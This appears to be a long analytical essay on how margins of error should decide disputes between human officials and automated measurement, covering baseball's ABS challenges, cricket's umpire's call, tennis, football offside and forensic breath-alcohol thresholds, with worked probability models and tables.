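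The result does not depend much on the exact inputs. A machine standard deviation of 0.25 inch raises the break-even reading to 0.038 inch, and the chance of a strike at a tenth of an inch drops to 60%. With a standard deviation of 0.15 inch, the break-even reading is 0.014 inch and the chance of a strike is 72%. Using the transition width for curveballs, 0.94 inch, gives a break-even reading of 0.021 inch.

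Umpires also favor strikes near the ABS edge. They wrongly called strikes on 25.0% of the four-seam fastballs just outside the zone, and wrongly called balls on 15.4% of those just inside. If pitches are spread evenly, this means umpires switch from ball to strike about 0.3 inch outside the ABS edge. With that boundary, the break-even reading becomes 0.029 inch when the umpire has called a ball and 0.020 inch when the umpire has called a strike.

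The calculation doesn't require pitches to be spread perfectly evenly. If they became 20% rarer with every inch towards the middle of the zone, the break-even reading would rise by less than a hundredth of an inch.

Umpires would have to be much better to make a large difference. Their transition width would have to shrink to 0.1 inch, about an eighth of what it is, for the break-even reading to reach 0.2 inch (one machine standard deviation).

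### Calls within the machine's margin of error

After the first weekend of the season, *MLB 2026* (Passan, 2026) reported a common objection that ABS's margin of error is larger than the distance by which it overturns some calls. Players made 175 challenges in the first 47 games. Twelve involved pitches within the stated margin of error of a sixth of an inch, and 42 came down to less than half an inch.

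The objection is right about the facts. If ABS had disagreed with the umpire on all twelve of those pitches, it would probably have been wrong on about five, but the umpire would have been wrong on the other seven or so. When a reading is within the machine's error, the machine may be wrong, but the person may be even more likely to be wrong, so choosing between them requires both error rates.

Jorgenswest draws the opposite conclusion and proposes treating readings within 0.4 or 0.5 inch as inconclusive and keeping the umpire's call. One commenter on the post, annismark, pointed out that the error can go in either direction. A pitch shown 0.25 inch inside the zone might be 0.15 inch outside, but it might just as well be 0.65 inch inside, so the uncertainty is not evidence for the umpire's call.

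The model gives an estimate of such a margin's effect. Suppose pitches are spread evenly around the edges, and ABS and the umpire disagree on 1,000 of them. ABS is right on about 925 and the umpire on about 75. Roughly 305 of the ABS readings are within 0.4 inch of the edge, and ABS is right on about 230 of those. A 0.4-inch margin would therefore let stand about 75 correct umpire calls and about 230 wrong ones.

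In The Rich Eisen Show's *Should There be Some Leeway in MLB's New ABS Challenge System?*, Rich Eisen suggested a wider margin that would let the original call stand within roughly an inch on either side of the edge. In the model, that margin would protect hardly any more correct calls and would preserve about 545 wrong ones. A margin of 0.024 inch, the break-even reading, would prevent only about one mistake per 1,000 disagreements compared with no margin.

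Jorgenswest also argues that umpires are better than their published accuracy of 92.83%, because some of the calls counted against them were correct and ABS had the pitch in the wrong place. This is true, but under the model their true accuracy would be only about 92.9%. Tracking errors also hide umpires' mistakes when ABS gets the same pitch wrong, and the two effects almost cancel out.

These figures cover every disagreement, but players challenge only some of them. A player who challenges has also seen the pitch and thinks the umpire was wrong. When the ABS reading agrees with the player, this is usually a further reason to side with ABS.

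### When one mistake costs more than the other

A wider margin is easier to justify if overturning a correct call is worse than leaving a wrong one. For example, a mistaken reversal might damage an umpire's authority more than an uncorrected error would, or a league might want to change as few decisions as possible.

Let *W* be the cost of overturning a correct call, *M* the cost of leaving a wrong one, and *p* the probability that the original call is wrong. Overturning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and leaving the call has an expected cost of *pM*. The machine should overturn the call when

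*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If both costs are equal, the threshold is 50%. The following table converts other cost ratios into ABS readings, using the same standard deviation and transition width as before.

| Cost of overturning a correct call, compared with leaving a wrong one | Probability needed | ABS reading needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.02 inch |
| 3 times as high | 75% | 0.16 inch |
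| 9 times as high | 90% | 0.28 inch |
| 19 times as high | 95% | 0.36 inch |
| 99 times as high | 99% | 0.49 inch |

The half-inch margin therefore makes sense only for someone willing to leave about 100 wrong calls in place to avoid one mistaken reversal. Someone could hold that view, but it is a judgment about how much worse a mistaken reversal is than a wrong call left in place, and the camera's error figure alone does not support it.

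UmpScorecards, a website that grades baseball umpires, has used a 90% threshold for grading calls rather than overturning them. According to its *Accuracy and Expected Stats*, the site counted a call as wrong only if the probability of an error was above 90%, which it preferred to a hard cutoff at the edge of the strike zone or a universal 1-inch margin. A high threshold makes sense for a grade, because an unfair mark against an umpire does harm and nobody has to decide what happens to the batter. For 2026 the site switched to the official ABS zone, and its *Automated Balls and Strikes* notes that MLB's challenge system appears to have no margin of error.

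The harm from an error can also depend on the outcome instead of on whether the call changes. If missing a cancer were nine times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, a breast-screening clinic should recall any woman whose probability of cancer was above 10%, even if the radiologist and the software both rated her as probably healthy.

Baseball players face a similar calculation when they decide whether to challenge a call. *Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a player should challenge when *qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*. Here *q* is the probability that ABS will overturn the call, *G* is the runs the team can expect to gain from the correction, and *L* is the runs it can expect to lose later from having one fewer challenge.

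One of their examples is a called third strike against Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals, with two outs and runners on first and second. Tracking put the pitch 2.43 inches outside the zone. Marte did not challenge, and the inning ended. A successful challenge would have loaded the bases and been worth 0.782 expected runs.

Suppose Marte's impression was that the pitch had missed by those same 2.43 inches. The researchers estimate the standard deviation of batters' impressions at 2.90 inches. If every true position were equally likely, the chance that the pitch was outside would be Φ(2.43/2.90), or 80%. Their estimate is only 39.2%, because they start from where called strikes with the same count cross the plate, and most of those pitches really are strikes. Assuming that pitches are evenly spread does no harm for a camera with an error of 0.2 inch, but it is badly misleading for a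 batter with an error of nearly 3 inches. The 2.90 inches may overstate how poorly batters see, since it also includes inconsistency in deciding when to challenge, and the researchers cannot separate the two with their data.

Even at 39.2%, Marte should have challenged unless losing a challenge would reduce the team's expected scoring by more than 0.50 runs. The researchers' best policy gains about 0.54 runs per game for both teams together, or 0.27 per team, so one lost challenge is very unlikely to matter that much. A player can reasonably request a review that will probably fail, because the call changes only if the machine's measurement shows it was wrong.

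### When the person knows something the machine does not

People sometimes notice evidence that the machine does not record. We can include it by multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one answer is true than if the other is.

Suppose a tennis system whose error has a standard deviation of 4 mm shows a ball 4 mm out. The odds are about 5.3 to 1 that it was out. But the line judge saw a puff of chalk rise from the line. If chalk rises on 60% of balls that touch the line and on 2% of balls that narrowly miss it, the likelihood ratio is 30 in favor of the ball being in. The odds are now 30 / 5.3, or about 5.7 to 1, that the ball was in, so the judge's call should stand.

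This works only for information that the estimate of the person's accuracy doesn't already include. Umpires already use what they see of the ball's movement to make their calls, and the transition width of 0.82 inch comes from those calls. Jorgenswest would trust umpires on the closest pitches because they see the ball's whole movement, but that would count the same information twice. To reverse the model's answer at 0.1 inch, an umpire would need separate evidence at least 1.8 times as likely if the pitch was a ball as if it was a strike. At 0.4 inch, the evidence would have to be about 31 times as likely.

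### Bias and shared errors

The break-even formula also assumes that the machine's errors average out to zero. If the cameras in one ballpark place every pitch 0.1 inch too far inside the strike zone, a reading of 0.1 inch means the pitch was most likely right on the edge. If the umpire called a ball, the chance that the pitch was a strike is only 45%, and the call should stand. The break-even reading in that ballpark is 0.124 inch.

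A league that knows the bias can subtract it. If the league knows only that the bias varies between ballparks with a standard deviation of 0.1 inch, it can add this to the machine's uncertainty. The combined standard deviation is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or 0.22 inch, and the break-even reading rises only to about 0.03 inch. That threshold is reasonable on average, but in a ballpark with a large bias, the same side would keep losing close calls all season.

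A mismatch between the machine and the rule, like the one Wang and colleagues describe between the ABS and rulebook strike zones, can cause a much larger bias. An umpire who called a steeply dropping curveball a strike could be right under the rulebook even if ABS clearly showed a ball. A margin based on camera error would not account for this mismatch.

Some errors affect the person and the machine in the same way. For example, both the radiologist and the software may miss a tumour hidden behind dense tissue on a mammogram. Shared errors can't cause a disagreement, so when the two disagree, the person's call is evidence only about the machine's separate errors. If half the variance of ABS's errors also affected the umpire, the break-even reading would fall by half, to 0.012 inch. The greater danger is that the person and the machine make the same mistake and agree, because a rule that applies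 only to disagreements can't correct it.

### Rare faults far from the line

The calculation so far assumes that the machine makes only small errors. Tracking systems can also fail completely, for example by following the wrong object or using the wrong batter's height. Under a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 inch, a 4-inch error is practically impossible, so these failures need a separate calculation.

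Suppose that one reading in 1,000 is a false track, unrelated to where the pitch went, and that the umpire disagrees with a false track half the time. Take a million pitches that ABS shows 4 inches inside the zone. About 1,000 are false tracks, and the umpire calls a ball on 500 of them. On the other 999,000, the fitted curve predicts that umpires will wrongly call a ball 0.76% of the time, or about 7,550 times. If the umpire has called a ball, the chance that the track is false is therefore 500 out of 8,050, or about 6%.

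At 6 inches inside the zone, umpires should wrongly call a ball on only about 660 of the 999,000 correctly tracked pitches. Machine faults cause the other 500 disagreements, or 43% of the total. Beyond about 6.2 inches, a disagreement is more likely to come from a machine fault than from an umpire's mistake.

These percentages depend on the assumed fault rate and on extending the umpires' curve well beyond the 3 inches for which it was fitted. Umpires also have lapses that have little to do with distance, such as losing sight of the ball. Passan describes umpire Tripp Gibson calling a strike on a pitch 4.3 inches outside the zone. If umpires have such a lapse on one pitch in 500, whatever its location, the chance of a fault after a contrary call falls to about 5% at 4 inches and 16% at 6 inches.

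When the umpire and ABS agree, a false track is less likely. Matt Wallner of the Minnesota Twins challenged a called strike that ABS placed 4.8 inches inside the zone. Because the umpire had also called it a strike, the chance of a false track was about 1 in 2,000, half the assumed rate.

Faults also limit how certain a reading can be when a pitch is a moderate distance from the edge of the zone. If ABS shows a pitch 1 inch inside the zone and the umpire has called a ball, the chance of a fault is about 1 in 450. Requiring a 1-inch margin to overturn the call would therefore make sense only if overturning a correct call were about 450 times as bad as leaving a wrong one.

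With these numbers, when ABS contradicts the umpire, it is most reliable on pitches about three quarters of an inch from the edge. Ordinary measurement error is the main risk closer to the edge, and a fault is the main risk farther away. A margin around the edge does not prevent faults. When the two disagree by several inches, someone should check the video before the call changes.

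## What sports do with a ruling inside the margin of error

A league that only wanted to minimize wrong calls would need almost no margin within which the human call stands against the machine's estimate. Tennis and baseball accept the machine's best estimate, however close the call. In cricket, the umpire's decision can stand even when tracking shows the ball overlapping the stumps by more than 3 cm. Football competitions differ in how they treat a narrow offside.

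### How cricket reviews an lbw decision

The third umpire first checks that the delivery was legal and that the ball missed the bat. Under the ICC conditions, the tracking system then gives results for pitching, impact and wickets. Each result depends on where the ball's centre is, which is why commentators talk about "half the ball".

Pitching is where the ball bounced. If its centre landed outside the line of leg stump, the batter is not out, whatever the umpire decided. Australia's Alex Carey was not out under this rule against England in Hobart, when just over half the ball landed outside the line. *Umpire's Call explained*, an article on Cricket Australia's website, adds that the ICC declined to comment on why this step has no umpire's call.

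Impact is where the ball struck the batter. The result is "in line" if the ball's centre was between the outer edges of the outer stumps, "umpire's call" if part of the ball was but its centre was not, and "outside" if no part of the ball was. Wickets is where the ball would have gone next. A ball that would have touched the wicket is "hitting" if its centre would have been inside the wicket's outline, which includes the bails, and "umpire's call" if its centre would have been outside.

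Tracking must show both "in line" and "hitting" to reverse a not-out decision. To reverse an out decision, it must show that the ball pitched outside leg stump, struck the batter wholly outside the line, or would have missed the wicket altogether. The impact test is looser for a batter who did not try to play the ball.

A not-out decision also stands if the ball struck the batter 300 cm or more from the stumps. Between 250 and 300 cm, it stands if the ball travelled less than 40 cm between bouncing and striking the batter. *Umpire's Call explained* describes a ball that struck Australia's Aaron Finch 290 cm from the stumps, too close for the 300 cm rule to apply.

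At the 2026 T20 World Cup, each team could make two unsuccessful reviews per innings. A review did not count against this limit if umpire's call was the only reason the decision stood. But a fielding team still lost a review if the ball had pitched a millimetre outside leg stump, or if replays of a disputed catch were inconclusive.

The main changes the ICC announced to its playing conditions for series starting on or after 1 October 2026 do not concern umpire's call or any other part of DRS. *Key changes across formats with new ICC Playing Conditions* (Tripathi, 2026), published on the ICC's website, and Geo News' *ICC introduces key changes to playing conditions across formats* (2026) list the changes, which include penalties for batters who waste time and new size limits for the balls used in women's cricket.

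### The same ball, out and not out

Suppose a ball pitches in line and strikes the pad in line, 1.8 metres from the stumps. Tracking shows it would have overlapped the outside of leg stump by 16 mm. A cricket ball has a radius of about 36 mm, so its centre would have passed 20 mm outside the stump, which makes the result umpire's call.

When the ball track falls inside the margin of error, the umpire's original call stands, so the same track can lead to opposite results. A batter given out is still out after asking for a review, and a batter given not out stays in after the fielding captain asks for one.

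Changing the track slightly shows where the rule's limits are:

| Tracking result | If the umpire said out | If the umpire said not out |
|---|---|---|
| Misses leg stump by 1 mm | Changes to not out | Stays not out |
| Overlaps leg stump by 1 mm | Stays out | Stays not out |
| Overlaps leg stump by 35 mm | Stays out | Stays not out |
| Overlaps leg stump by 37 mm | Stays out | Changes to out |
| Hits middle stump, but struck the pad 310 cm away | Stays out | Stays not out |

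### Why measurement error does not explain the margin

At the side of the wicket, the margin runs from the point where the ball would just touch the stump to 36 mm further in, so it covers only balls that tracking shows hitting. A margin based on measurement error would also cover balls shown narrowly missing, because they might have hit.

Based on Hawk-Eye's older error figure for its predictions, a 95% margin would be about 12 mm on each side of the point of contact. If the errors follow a normal curve and balls are spread evenly around the edge of the stump, 44% of balls shown missing by 1 mm would really have hit, but the rule still reverses an out decision on that evidence. Under the same assumptions, more than 99% of balls shown overlapping the stump by 16 mm would really have hit, yet a not-out decision stands.

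Under the ICC conditions, the third umpire leaves the original decision in place unless he or she has "a high degree of confidence" that it should change. A measured miss of 1 mm has a 56% chance of being right, which is not a high degree of confidence in any ordinary sense.

Paul Hawkins, who founded Hawk-Eye, gives a different origin for the margin. In an interview reported by Wisden, he said the ICC had to persuade umpires who did not want technology to prove them wrong, so the original margins copied the allowance it already used when assessing their lbw decisions. Hawkins said Hawk-Eye was "a lot, lot more accurate than the size of the umpire's call area". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the company's published error figures also suggest this.

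The margin also doesn't widen gradually as the prediction becomes less certain. By the simplified two-point formula for predicted paths, the predicted position at the stumps is about 3.5 times as uncertain for a ball that bounces 20 cm in front of a pad 1 metre from the stumps as for a ball tracked for 2 metres after bouncing and predicted for 2 more. Both balls get the same half-ball margin, because the 40 cm rule only applies when the batter is more than 250 cm from the stumps.

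The distance rules come closest to allowing for measurement uncertainty, but they too work in only one direction. When the pad is 310 cm from the stumps, cricket's rules treat the prediction as too uncertain to give a batter out, but still allow it to reverse an out decision if it shows the ball missing by a millimetre.

Cricket's tradition of giving the batter the benefit of the doubt might explain this difference, but not the whole rule. If the batter always got the benefit, an out decision would also be overturned when the ball was shown overlapping the stump by only 1 mm. The margin is better described as deference to the umpire, limited by a law that requires the ball to hit the wicket.

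### How the ICC moved the margin

The ICC has adjusted these boundaries repeatedly. At the 2011 World Cup, the distance rule applied beyond 2.5 metres. Umpires applied it inconsistently in the first two weeks, so the ICC issued a directive during the tournament. ESPNcricinfo, a cricket news site, reported that umpires could now consider reversing a not-out decision beyond that distance if the ball was projected to hit any part of middle stump.

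In October 2012 the ICC widened the margin for where the ball hit the pad to match the one for where it would hit the stumps. According to ESPNcricinfo's *Amended playing conditions to take effect* (2012), a review could then overturn a not-out decision only if the ball's centre was inside a line down the middle of the outer stump. With a stump about 38 mm thick, the ball had to reach about 55 mm inward from the stump's outer edge.

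The ICC moved that line to the outer edge of the stump in September 2016. This widened the zone for the ball's centre by 38 mm, 19 mm on each side, according to ESPNcricinfo's *New DRS rule for lbws is great news for bowlers* (2016). The margin at the side of the wicket shrank by roughly a third, from about 55 mm to 36 mm.

In 2017 the ICC ruled that teams would no longer lose a review when the result was umpire's call. This left the margin unchanged but made it less risky to challenge a close decision. At the same time, the ICC stopped topping up teams' reviews after 80 overs in Tests (five-day internationals).

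*ICC cricket committee makes key change to lbw reviews in DRS* (Muthu, 2021) reported that the next change would raise the top of the wicket zone from the bottom of the bails to the top. The laws let the bails stand up to 13 mm above the stumps, so the change brought the margin at the top into line with the one at the sides. *Umpire's Call explained* describes how Australia's Mitchell Starc survived a review in December 2020 because the ball was only clipping the bails. After the change, the same ball would have reversed the decision.

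The 2016 and 2021 changes made it easier for bowlers to win a review. Better cameras might justify a smaller margin, but more accurate prediction is not a reason for the ICC to measure from the edge of a stump instead of its middle, or from the top of a bail instead of the bottom.

### When the original decision was a guess

A default that protects the umpire's decision makes most sense when the umpire had a good view, but cricket's former rule for low catches applied whether or not the umpire had one. When on-field umpires asked the third umpire whether a fielder had caught the ball cleanly, they first had to give a "soft signal" of out or not out.

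According to Wisden, the ICC introduced the soft signal because third umpires were rejecting catches on inconclusive evidence. But the ICC required on-field umpires to give a signal even when they were unsure. ESPNcricinfo's *ICC scraps soft-signal rule for contentious catches* explains that the third umpire needed conclusive evidence to overturn the signal, whether or not the on-field umpires had seen the catch clearly. An umpire with a blocked view could guess, and that guess stood whenever the replays were inconclusive.

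Even with this default, some decisions were still disputed. In January 2023, South Africa's Simon Harmer appeared to catch Australia's Marnus Labuschagne. The third umpire disallowed the catch, although The New Daily's *International Cricket Council scraps ‘unnecessary’ soft signal for umpires before WTC final* (2023) called the replays "inconclusive at best".

The ICC ended the soft signal on 1 June 2023. Sourav Ganguly, who chairs the ICC's men's cricket committee, called the signals "unnecessary and at times confusing" in the ICC's *Prominent change to Playing Conditions revealed*. On-field umpires now consult the third umpire before anyone makes a decision. The current conditions specify a default for unclear boundary replays but none for unclear catches, so the third umpire has to decide those.

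A similar problem has since appeared in lbw reviews. If an umpire gives a batter out caught and the review shows that the ball hit only the pad, the third umpire then checks for lbw. Gollapudi (2025), in *Stop clock for Tests, no ball change after use of saliva*, reports that the default for this second check changed in 2025 from not out to out, so an umpire's call result now dismisses the batter. The rule gives weight to an lbw decision that the umpire never made, since the umpire thought the ball had hit the bat, which would have ruled out lbw.

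### The arguments over umpire's call

Date's *Television killed the umpiring star*, an essay on the 2016 change, gives the fullest defence of the rule. Date argues that DRS exists to review the umpire's answer, not to answer the appeal afresh. The predicted path is only an estimate, so a review should reverse a decision only if it can show the decision was wrong.

The former India batter Sachin Tendulkar took the opposite view in 2020. He argued that players ask for a review because they are unhappy with the umpire's decision, so once the third umpire takes over, the technology should decide, as it does in tennis. The disagreement is about whether the umpire's original decision should count beyond its value as evidence, which cameras cannot resolve.

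Date also compares the margin to a factor of safety in construction. Engineers make a concrete beam deeper than their calculations require, to cover things the calculations leave out. For ball tracking, these include differences between stadiums and in video quality. This is a good reason to make the margin somewhat larger than the known error. It does not explain why an out decision has no such protection when the ball is shown just missing, or why the allowance for a not-out decision should be three times the 95% range of Hawk-Eye's normal errors.

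Another defence is that reviews should correct only clear mistakes. In 2021 Anil Kumble, then head of the ICC's cricket committee, gave this reason for keeping umpire's call, along with the "element of prediction" in the technology. Players nevertheless use reviews to contest close decisions. Date reports that at the 2015 World Cup they reviewed 57 lbw decisions and got 8 changed. The rule itself partly explains the low success rate, since some of those reviews may have failed only because the ball was not hitting the stumps squarely enough.

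If clear mistakes were really the standard for overturning a decision, umpire's call should cover narrow misses as well as narrow hits. Date describes an lbw appeal against Tendulkar in the 2011 World Cup semi-final. Umpire Ian Gould gave him out, but the decision was overturned after tracking showed the ball narrowly missing leg stump. Date considers Gould's decision perfectly reasonable.

England's captain Ben Stokes called for the ICC to abolish umpire's call after a match in Rajkot, India, in 2024. "If the ball is hitting the stumps, it is hitting the stumps," he said. His complaint followed the dismissal of his teammate Zak Crawley. The umpire had given Crawley out, and the review upheld that decision as umpire's call, although the broadcast graphic mistakenly showed the ball missing. Stokes's proposal would not have saved Crawley, because the system had calculated that the ball would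 have clipped the wicket. Stokes survived in the next match because of umpire's call.

India's captain Virat Kohli had made the same proposal in 2021. According to *Umpire's call upheld as ICC makes DRS tweaks*, he said the rule was "creating a lot of confusion" and suggested giving the batter out if any part of the ball was hitting the stumps. Viewers would find this easier to follow, and identical tracks would always produce the same result. Defenders of the current rule can answer that umpires disagreed about such balls long before ball tracking, and that the rule only preserves an old inconsistency, though viewers can now see it.

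The third defence concerns umpires' authority. Date asks why cricket should make umpires stand in the sun for six hours if a review ignores their judgment. Baseball's experience weakens this argument. ABS decides every challenged pitch, but umpires still make the first call on all pitches, and most of those calls go unchallenged. Hawkins said that if cricket started afresh with the technology, it would probably have no reason for umpire's call.

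Hawkins also described a better argument, based on the balance between batters and bowlers. Umpires traditionally gave a batter not out when the ball seemed to be sliding past leg stump and would only have clipped its outside edge. Giving the batter out in all these cases would change what Hawkins called "the fabric of the game". This is a legitimate reason to protect batters, however accurate the cameras are.

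Cricket could preserve the balance between batters and bowlers without making the result depend on the umpire's original call. Suppose 100 reviewed balls would have clipped leg stump, with overlaps spread evenly between 0 and 36 mm, and umpires had given 40 of the batters out. A rule requiring an overlap of about 22 mm would also dismiss 40 batters, but would treat identical balls alike. However, either the lbw law would have to change, including for the many matches played without cameras, or reviews would have to use a different definition of lbw from the umpires on the field.

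### Tennis and football

In tennis, a ball measured at 0 mm counts as in. Hawkins told the same interviewer that the system calls a ball out only if it is at least 1 mm out, and that the graphics show a 0 mm ball as 1 mm in so that viewers can see the contact. The uncertainty is several times larger than that adjustment, but the system treats every player the same way.

A rule like umpire's call in cricket would be impossible at many tennis tournaments now. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic calling in 2025, so there is no human call to fall back on. A tournament that wanted to allow for a margin of error would have to favour one player, replay the point or ask the chair umpire to decide.

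Football needs two standards because a single goal can raise questions about both a possible foul and an attacker's position. For a possible foul, the video assistant referee (VAR), an official who watches replays, should recommend a change only for a "clear and obvious error" or a serious missed incident. An attacker is offside if the head, body or feet are nearer the goal line than both the ball and the second-last defender when a teammate plays the ball, and the attacker then becomes involved in play. VAR treats the attacker's position as a fact, so the referee can disallow a goal over a few centimetres even when the assistant referee's mistake was not obvious.

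In August 2019, VAR disallowed a Manchester City goal against West Ham because it placed Raheem Sterling 2.4 cm offside. A camera recording 50 frames a second takes a picture every 0.02 seconds. If an attacker and a defender are running in opposite directions at a combined 10 metres per second, their relative position changes by 20 cm between frames. Even if the operator picks the frame nearest to the kick, the error can reach 10 cm.

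The Premier League, England's top division, introduced a tolerance for offside decisions in 2021. If the lines marking the attacker and defender overlap, the attacker is onside, even if the assistant referee had raised the flag. The league kept a tolerance of 5 cm when it moved to semi-automated tracking in 2025. The top Dutch league had adopted a different rule in 2020. If the lines touch, the assistant referee's decision stands, as with umpire's call in cricket.

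A tolerance of 5 cm would not cover the largest timing error of a camera recording 50 frames a second. A sensor in the ball at the 2022 World Cup sent data 500 times a second, which reduces the largest timing error in the same example to about 1 cm. Errors in locating the players' bodies add to this.

Football's "clear and obvious" standard has no numerical threshold. Two officials can agree that a referee was probably wrong about a foul and still disagree about whether the error was clear. Cricket's half-ball test avoids disagreement over clarity because anyone can check whether the ball's centre was inside the line. However, a fixed threshold can leave a decision in place even when the tracking evidence against it is overwhelming.

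### Should baseball have a buffer?

Baseball considered the same issue in 2026. Its automated ball-strike system (ABS) has no buffer, so a challenge succeeds even if the pitch was on the other side of the strike zone's edge by only a tenth of an inch. Blum (2026) reported in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* that catchers' challenges succeeded far more often than batters' in the system's first season.

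Measurement error is a weak argument for the buffer that Jorgenswest and Rich Eisen want, because umpires are even less reliable than ABS on such close pitches. A better argument is that challenges should be for bad misses, and that nobody can fairly expect an umpire to see a tenth of an inch. A buffer would also preserve more of the value of catchers' framing.

The limit on challenges already gives players a reason not to question every close pitch, since a team starts with two and loses one each time a challenge fails. With a buffer, the league would also have to decide whether a team keeps its challenge when ABS shows that the umpire was wrong by too little to change the call. Until 2017, cricket teams lost their review in such cases.

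A half-inch buffer could have affected up to a quarter of the challenges in the season's opening games. A rule copied from cricket would create a much larger buffer for called balls. ABS would change a called ball to a strike only if at least half the baseball, or about 1.45 inches of its width, was inside the zone. The curve that Lee and colleagues fitted to umpires' calls implies that about three quarters of the strikes that umpires wrongly call balls don't meet that standard. All of those mistakes would stand, while ABS would still change a called strike to a ball even if the pitch barely missed the zone.

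Any buffer also has an edge. With a half-inch buffer, a pitch shown 0.49 inch inside the zone would remain a ball and one shown 0.51 inch inside would become a strike, although the difference is only a tenth of the system's standard deviation. An error there matters less for accuracy, because both pitches were almost certainly strikes. But the pitcher who lost the challenge at 0.49 inch would see the ball inside the zone on the stadium screen and would have the same complaint as Stokes and Kohli.

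## Forensic limits that give the accused the benefit of the doubt

Drink-driving enforcement in England and Wales has a buffer that protects the driver, whereas a buffer in baseball would protect the umpire's call. The legal limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 ml of breath, but prosecutors don't charge anyone with exceeding it on a reading below 40, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance. A driver with a reading of 38 avoids that charge, even though a police officer suspected drink and the instrument's best estimate is above the limit.

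### How a laboratory turns a reading into a verdict

A decision rule sets out how a laboratory allows for measurement uncertainty when it reports whether something meets a requirement. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires one from any laboratory that reports a pass or fail. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) explains that the laboratory must agree on the rule with its customer before starting work, unless the law or the specification already supplies one, and must document the risk of a wrong verdict. The same reading can pass under one rule and fail under another, so anyone who chose the rule after seeing the reading could determine the result.

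ILAC was the worldwide association of the bodies that accredit laboratories. APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC* reports that the new organisation took over ILAC's work on 1 January 2026.

The simplest rule, called simple acceptance or "shared risk", compares the reading directly with the limit. If the reading falls exactly on the limit, the verdict has a 50% chance of being wrong. The buyer and seller of a shipment of motor oil can reasonably agree to accept mistakes in both directions. In a criminal case, however, the laboratory's customer is the police or the prosecutor, and the accused, who would suffer from a false finding, has not agreed to that risk.

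A guard band moves the point of action away from the limit, to either side. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106, 2012) gives the example of a metal container that must withstand at least 490 kPa of pressure. The test has a standard deviation of 8.6 kPa. A cautious buyer might demand a reading two standard deviations above the minimum, or 507.2 kPa. A container that burst at 500 kPa would then fail, although it had an 88% chance of meeting the requirement. For a suspected offender, the authorities put the guard band on the non-compliant side of the limit instead, so someone who has probably broken the law may go unpunished.

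ILAC also describes a rule with four verdicts: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The two conditional verdicts cover readings inside the guard band. A breath reading of 38 µg would be a conditional fail, but a prosecutor must either bring the charge or drop it.

### The chance that a driver was over the limit

If the errors follow a normal curve and the reading is almost the only information about the true value, the probability that the true value exceeds the limit is

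P(true value > *L*) = Φ((*y* − *L*) / *s*).

Here *y* is the reading, *L* is the limit, *s* is the standard deviation of the measurement, and Φ is the same function as in the tennis example.

Suppose, for illustration, that a breath-testing instrument has a standard deviation of 2 µg. A reading of 38 µg is 1.5 standard deviations above the 35 µg limit, so about 1 in 15 drivers with that reading would not have exceeded the limit. At 40 µg, the proportion falls to about 1 in 160.

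The Forensic Science Regulator's *Guidance* (2026), which covers England and Wales, expresses the same idea as an interval. An expert can say that someone exceeded a legal limit only if the whole range of uncertainty lies above it. With an interval of two standard deviations on each side, a reading of 38 µg gives a range of 34 to 42, which includes the limit, while a reading of 40 gives 36 to 44, which is entirely above it.

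The reading needed for a chosen level of confidence is the limit plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is 1.64 for 95% confidence, 2.33 for 99% and 3.09 for 99.9%. For the invented instrument, the readings are 38.3, 39.7 and 41.2 µg. OIML gives a similar example of a police radar whose standard deviation is 2% of the measured speed. If the limit is 100 km/h, an officer who wants 99.9% confidence should act only on readings of at least 100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09), or about 107 km/h.

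The formula does not account for how common different alcohol levels are among the drivers police test. If the number of drivers fell by 10% with each extra microgram, more of the drivers with a reading of 38 would have true levels below 38 than above it. The probability that such a driver was over the limit would fall from 93% to 90%.

Drivers are also protected because they give two breath specimens and the law disregards the higher reading. If the two errors are independent, the lower reading is on average 1.1 µg below the true value. A driver exactly at the limit would have a 0.6% chance of reading 40 or more on one specimen, but only about a 1 in 26,000 chance of doing so on both. The second figure understates the risk because both specimens usually go through the same instrument, and a calibration error would raise both readings.

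Laboratories have traditionally made a similar allowance in blood tests. The limit is 80 mg of alcohol per 100 ml of blood, and they have deducted 6 mg from readings up to 100 mg and 6% from higher ones. A reading of 86 mg therefore became 80 mg, which does not exceed the limit.

### What a wider guard band costs

A guard band reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. For example, suppose police test 2,000 drivers whose true breath-alcohol levels are spread evenly between 25 and 45 µg, so 1,000 are under the limit and 1,000 are over it. The instrument again has a standard deviation of 2 µg, and each driver gives one specimen.

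| Lowest reading that leads to prosecution | Drivers under the limit who face prosecution | Drivers over the limit who escape it |
|---|---|---|
| 35 µg | 80 | 80 |
| 36 µg | 40 | 140 |
| 37 µg | 17 | 217 |
| 38 µg | 6 | 306 |
| 40 µg | Fewer than 1 | 500 |

The first 2 µg of guard band spare 63 innocent drivers and let another 137 offenders escape. Raising the threshold from 38 to 40 µg spares only 5 or 6 more and lets 194 escape. Most drivers who escape are only slightly over the limit. If someone's true level were 45 µg, the test would read 40 µg or higher more than 99% of the time.

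The formula from baseball also shows how much worse a wrongful prosecution must be than a missed offender to justify a given threshold. The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that means acting when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or 91%, which corresponds to 37.7 µg on this instrument. Measurement error alone justifies a threshold of 40 µg only if a wrongful prosecution is about 160 times as bad as a missed offender. With a more precise instrument, whose standard deviation was 1 µg, a threshold of 37.5 µg would still catch fewer than one innocent driver and would let only 250 offenders escape.

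A lower level of confidence is acceptable when the result leads only to another test. OIML describes a laboratory that screens farm animals for nandrolone, a steroid banned as a growth promoter but present naturally in some animals. The threshold is 2.00 µg per litre, and the laboratory wants 95% confidence before it calls a sample suspect and sends it for confirmation. It estimated its standard deviation, 0.20 µg per litre, from only ten samples, so it adds 1.83 standard deviations to the threshold instead of 1.64, which puts its action limit at 2.37 µg per litre.

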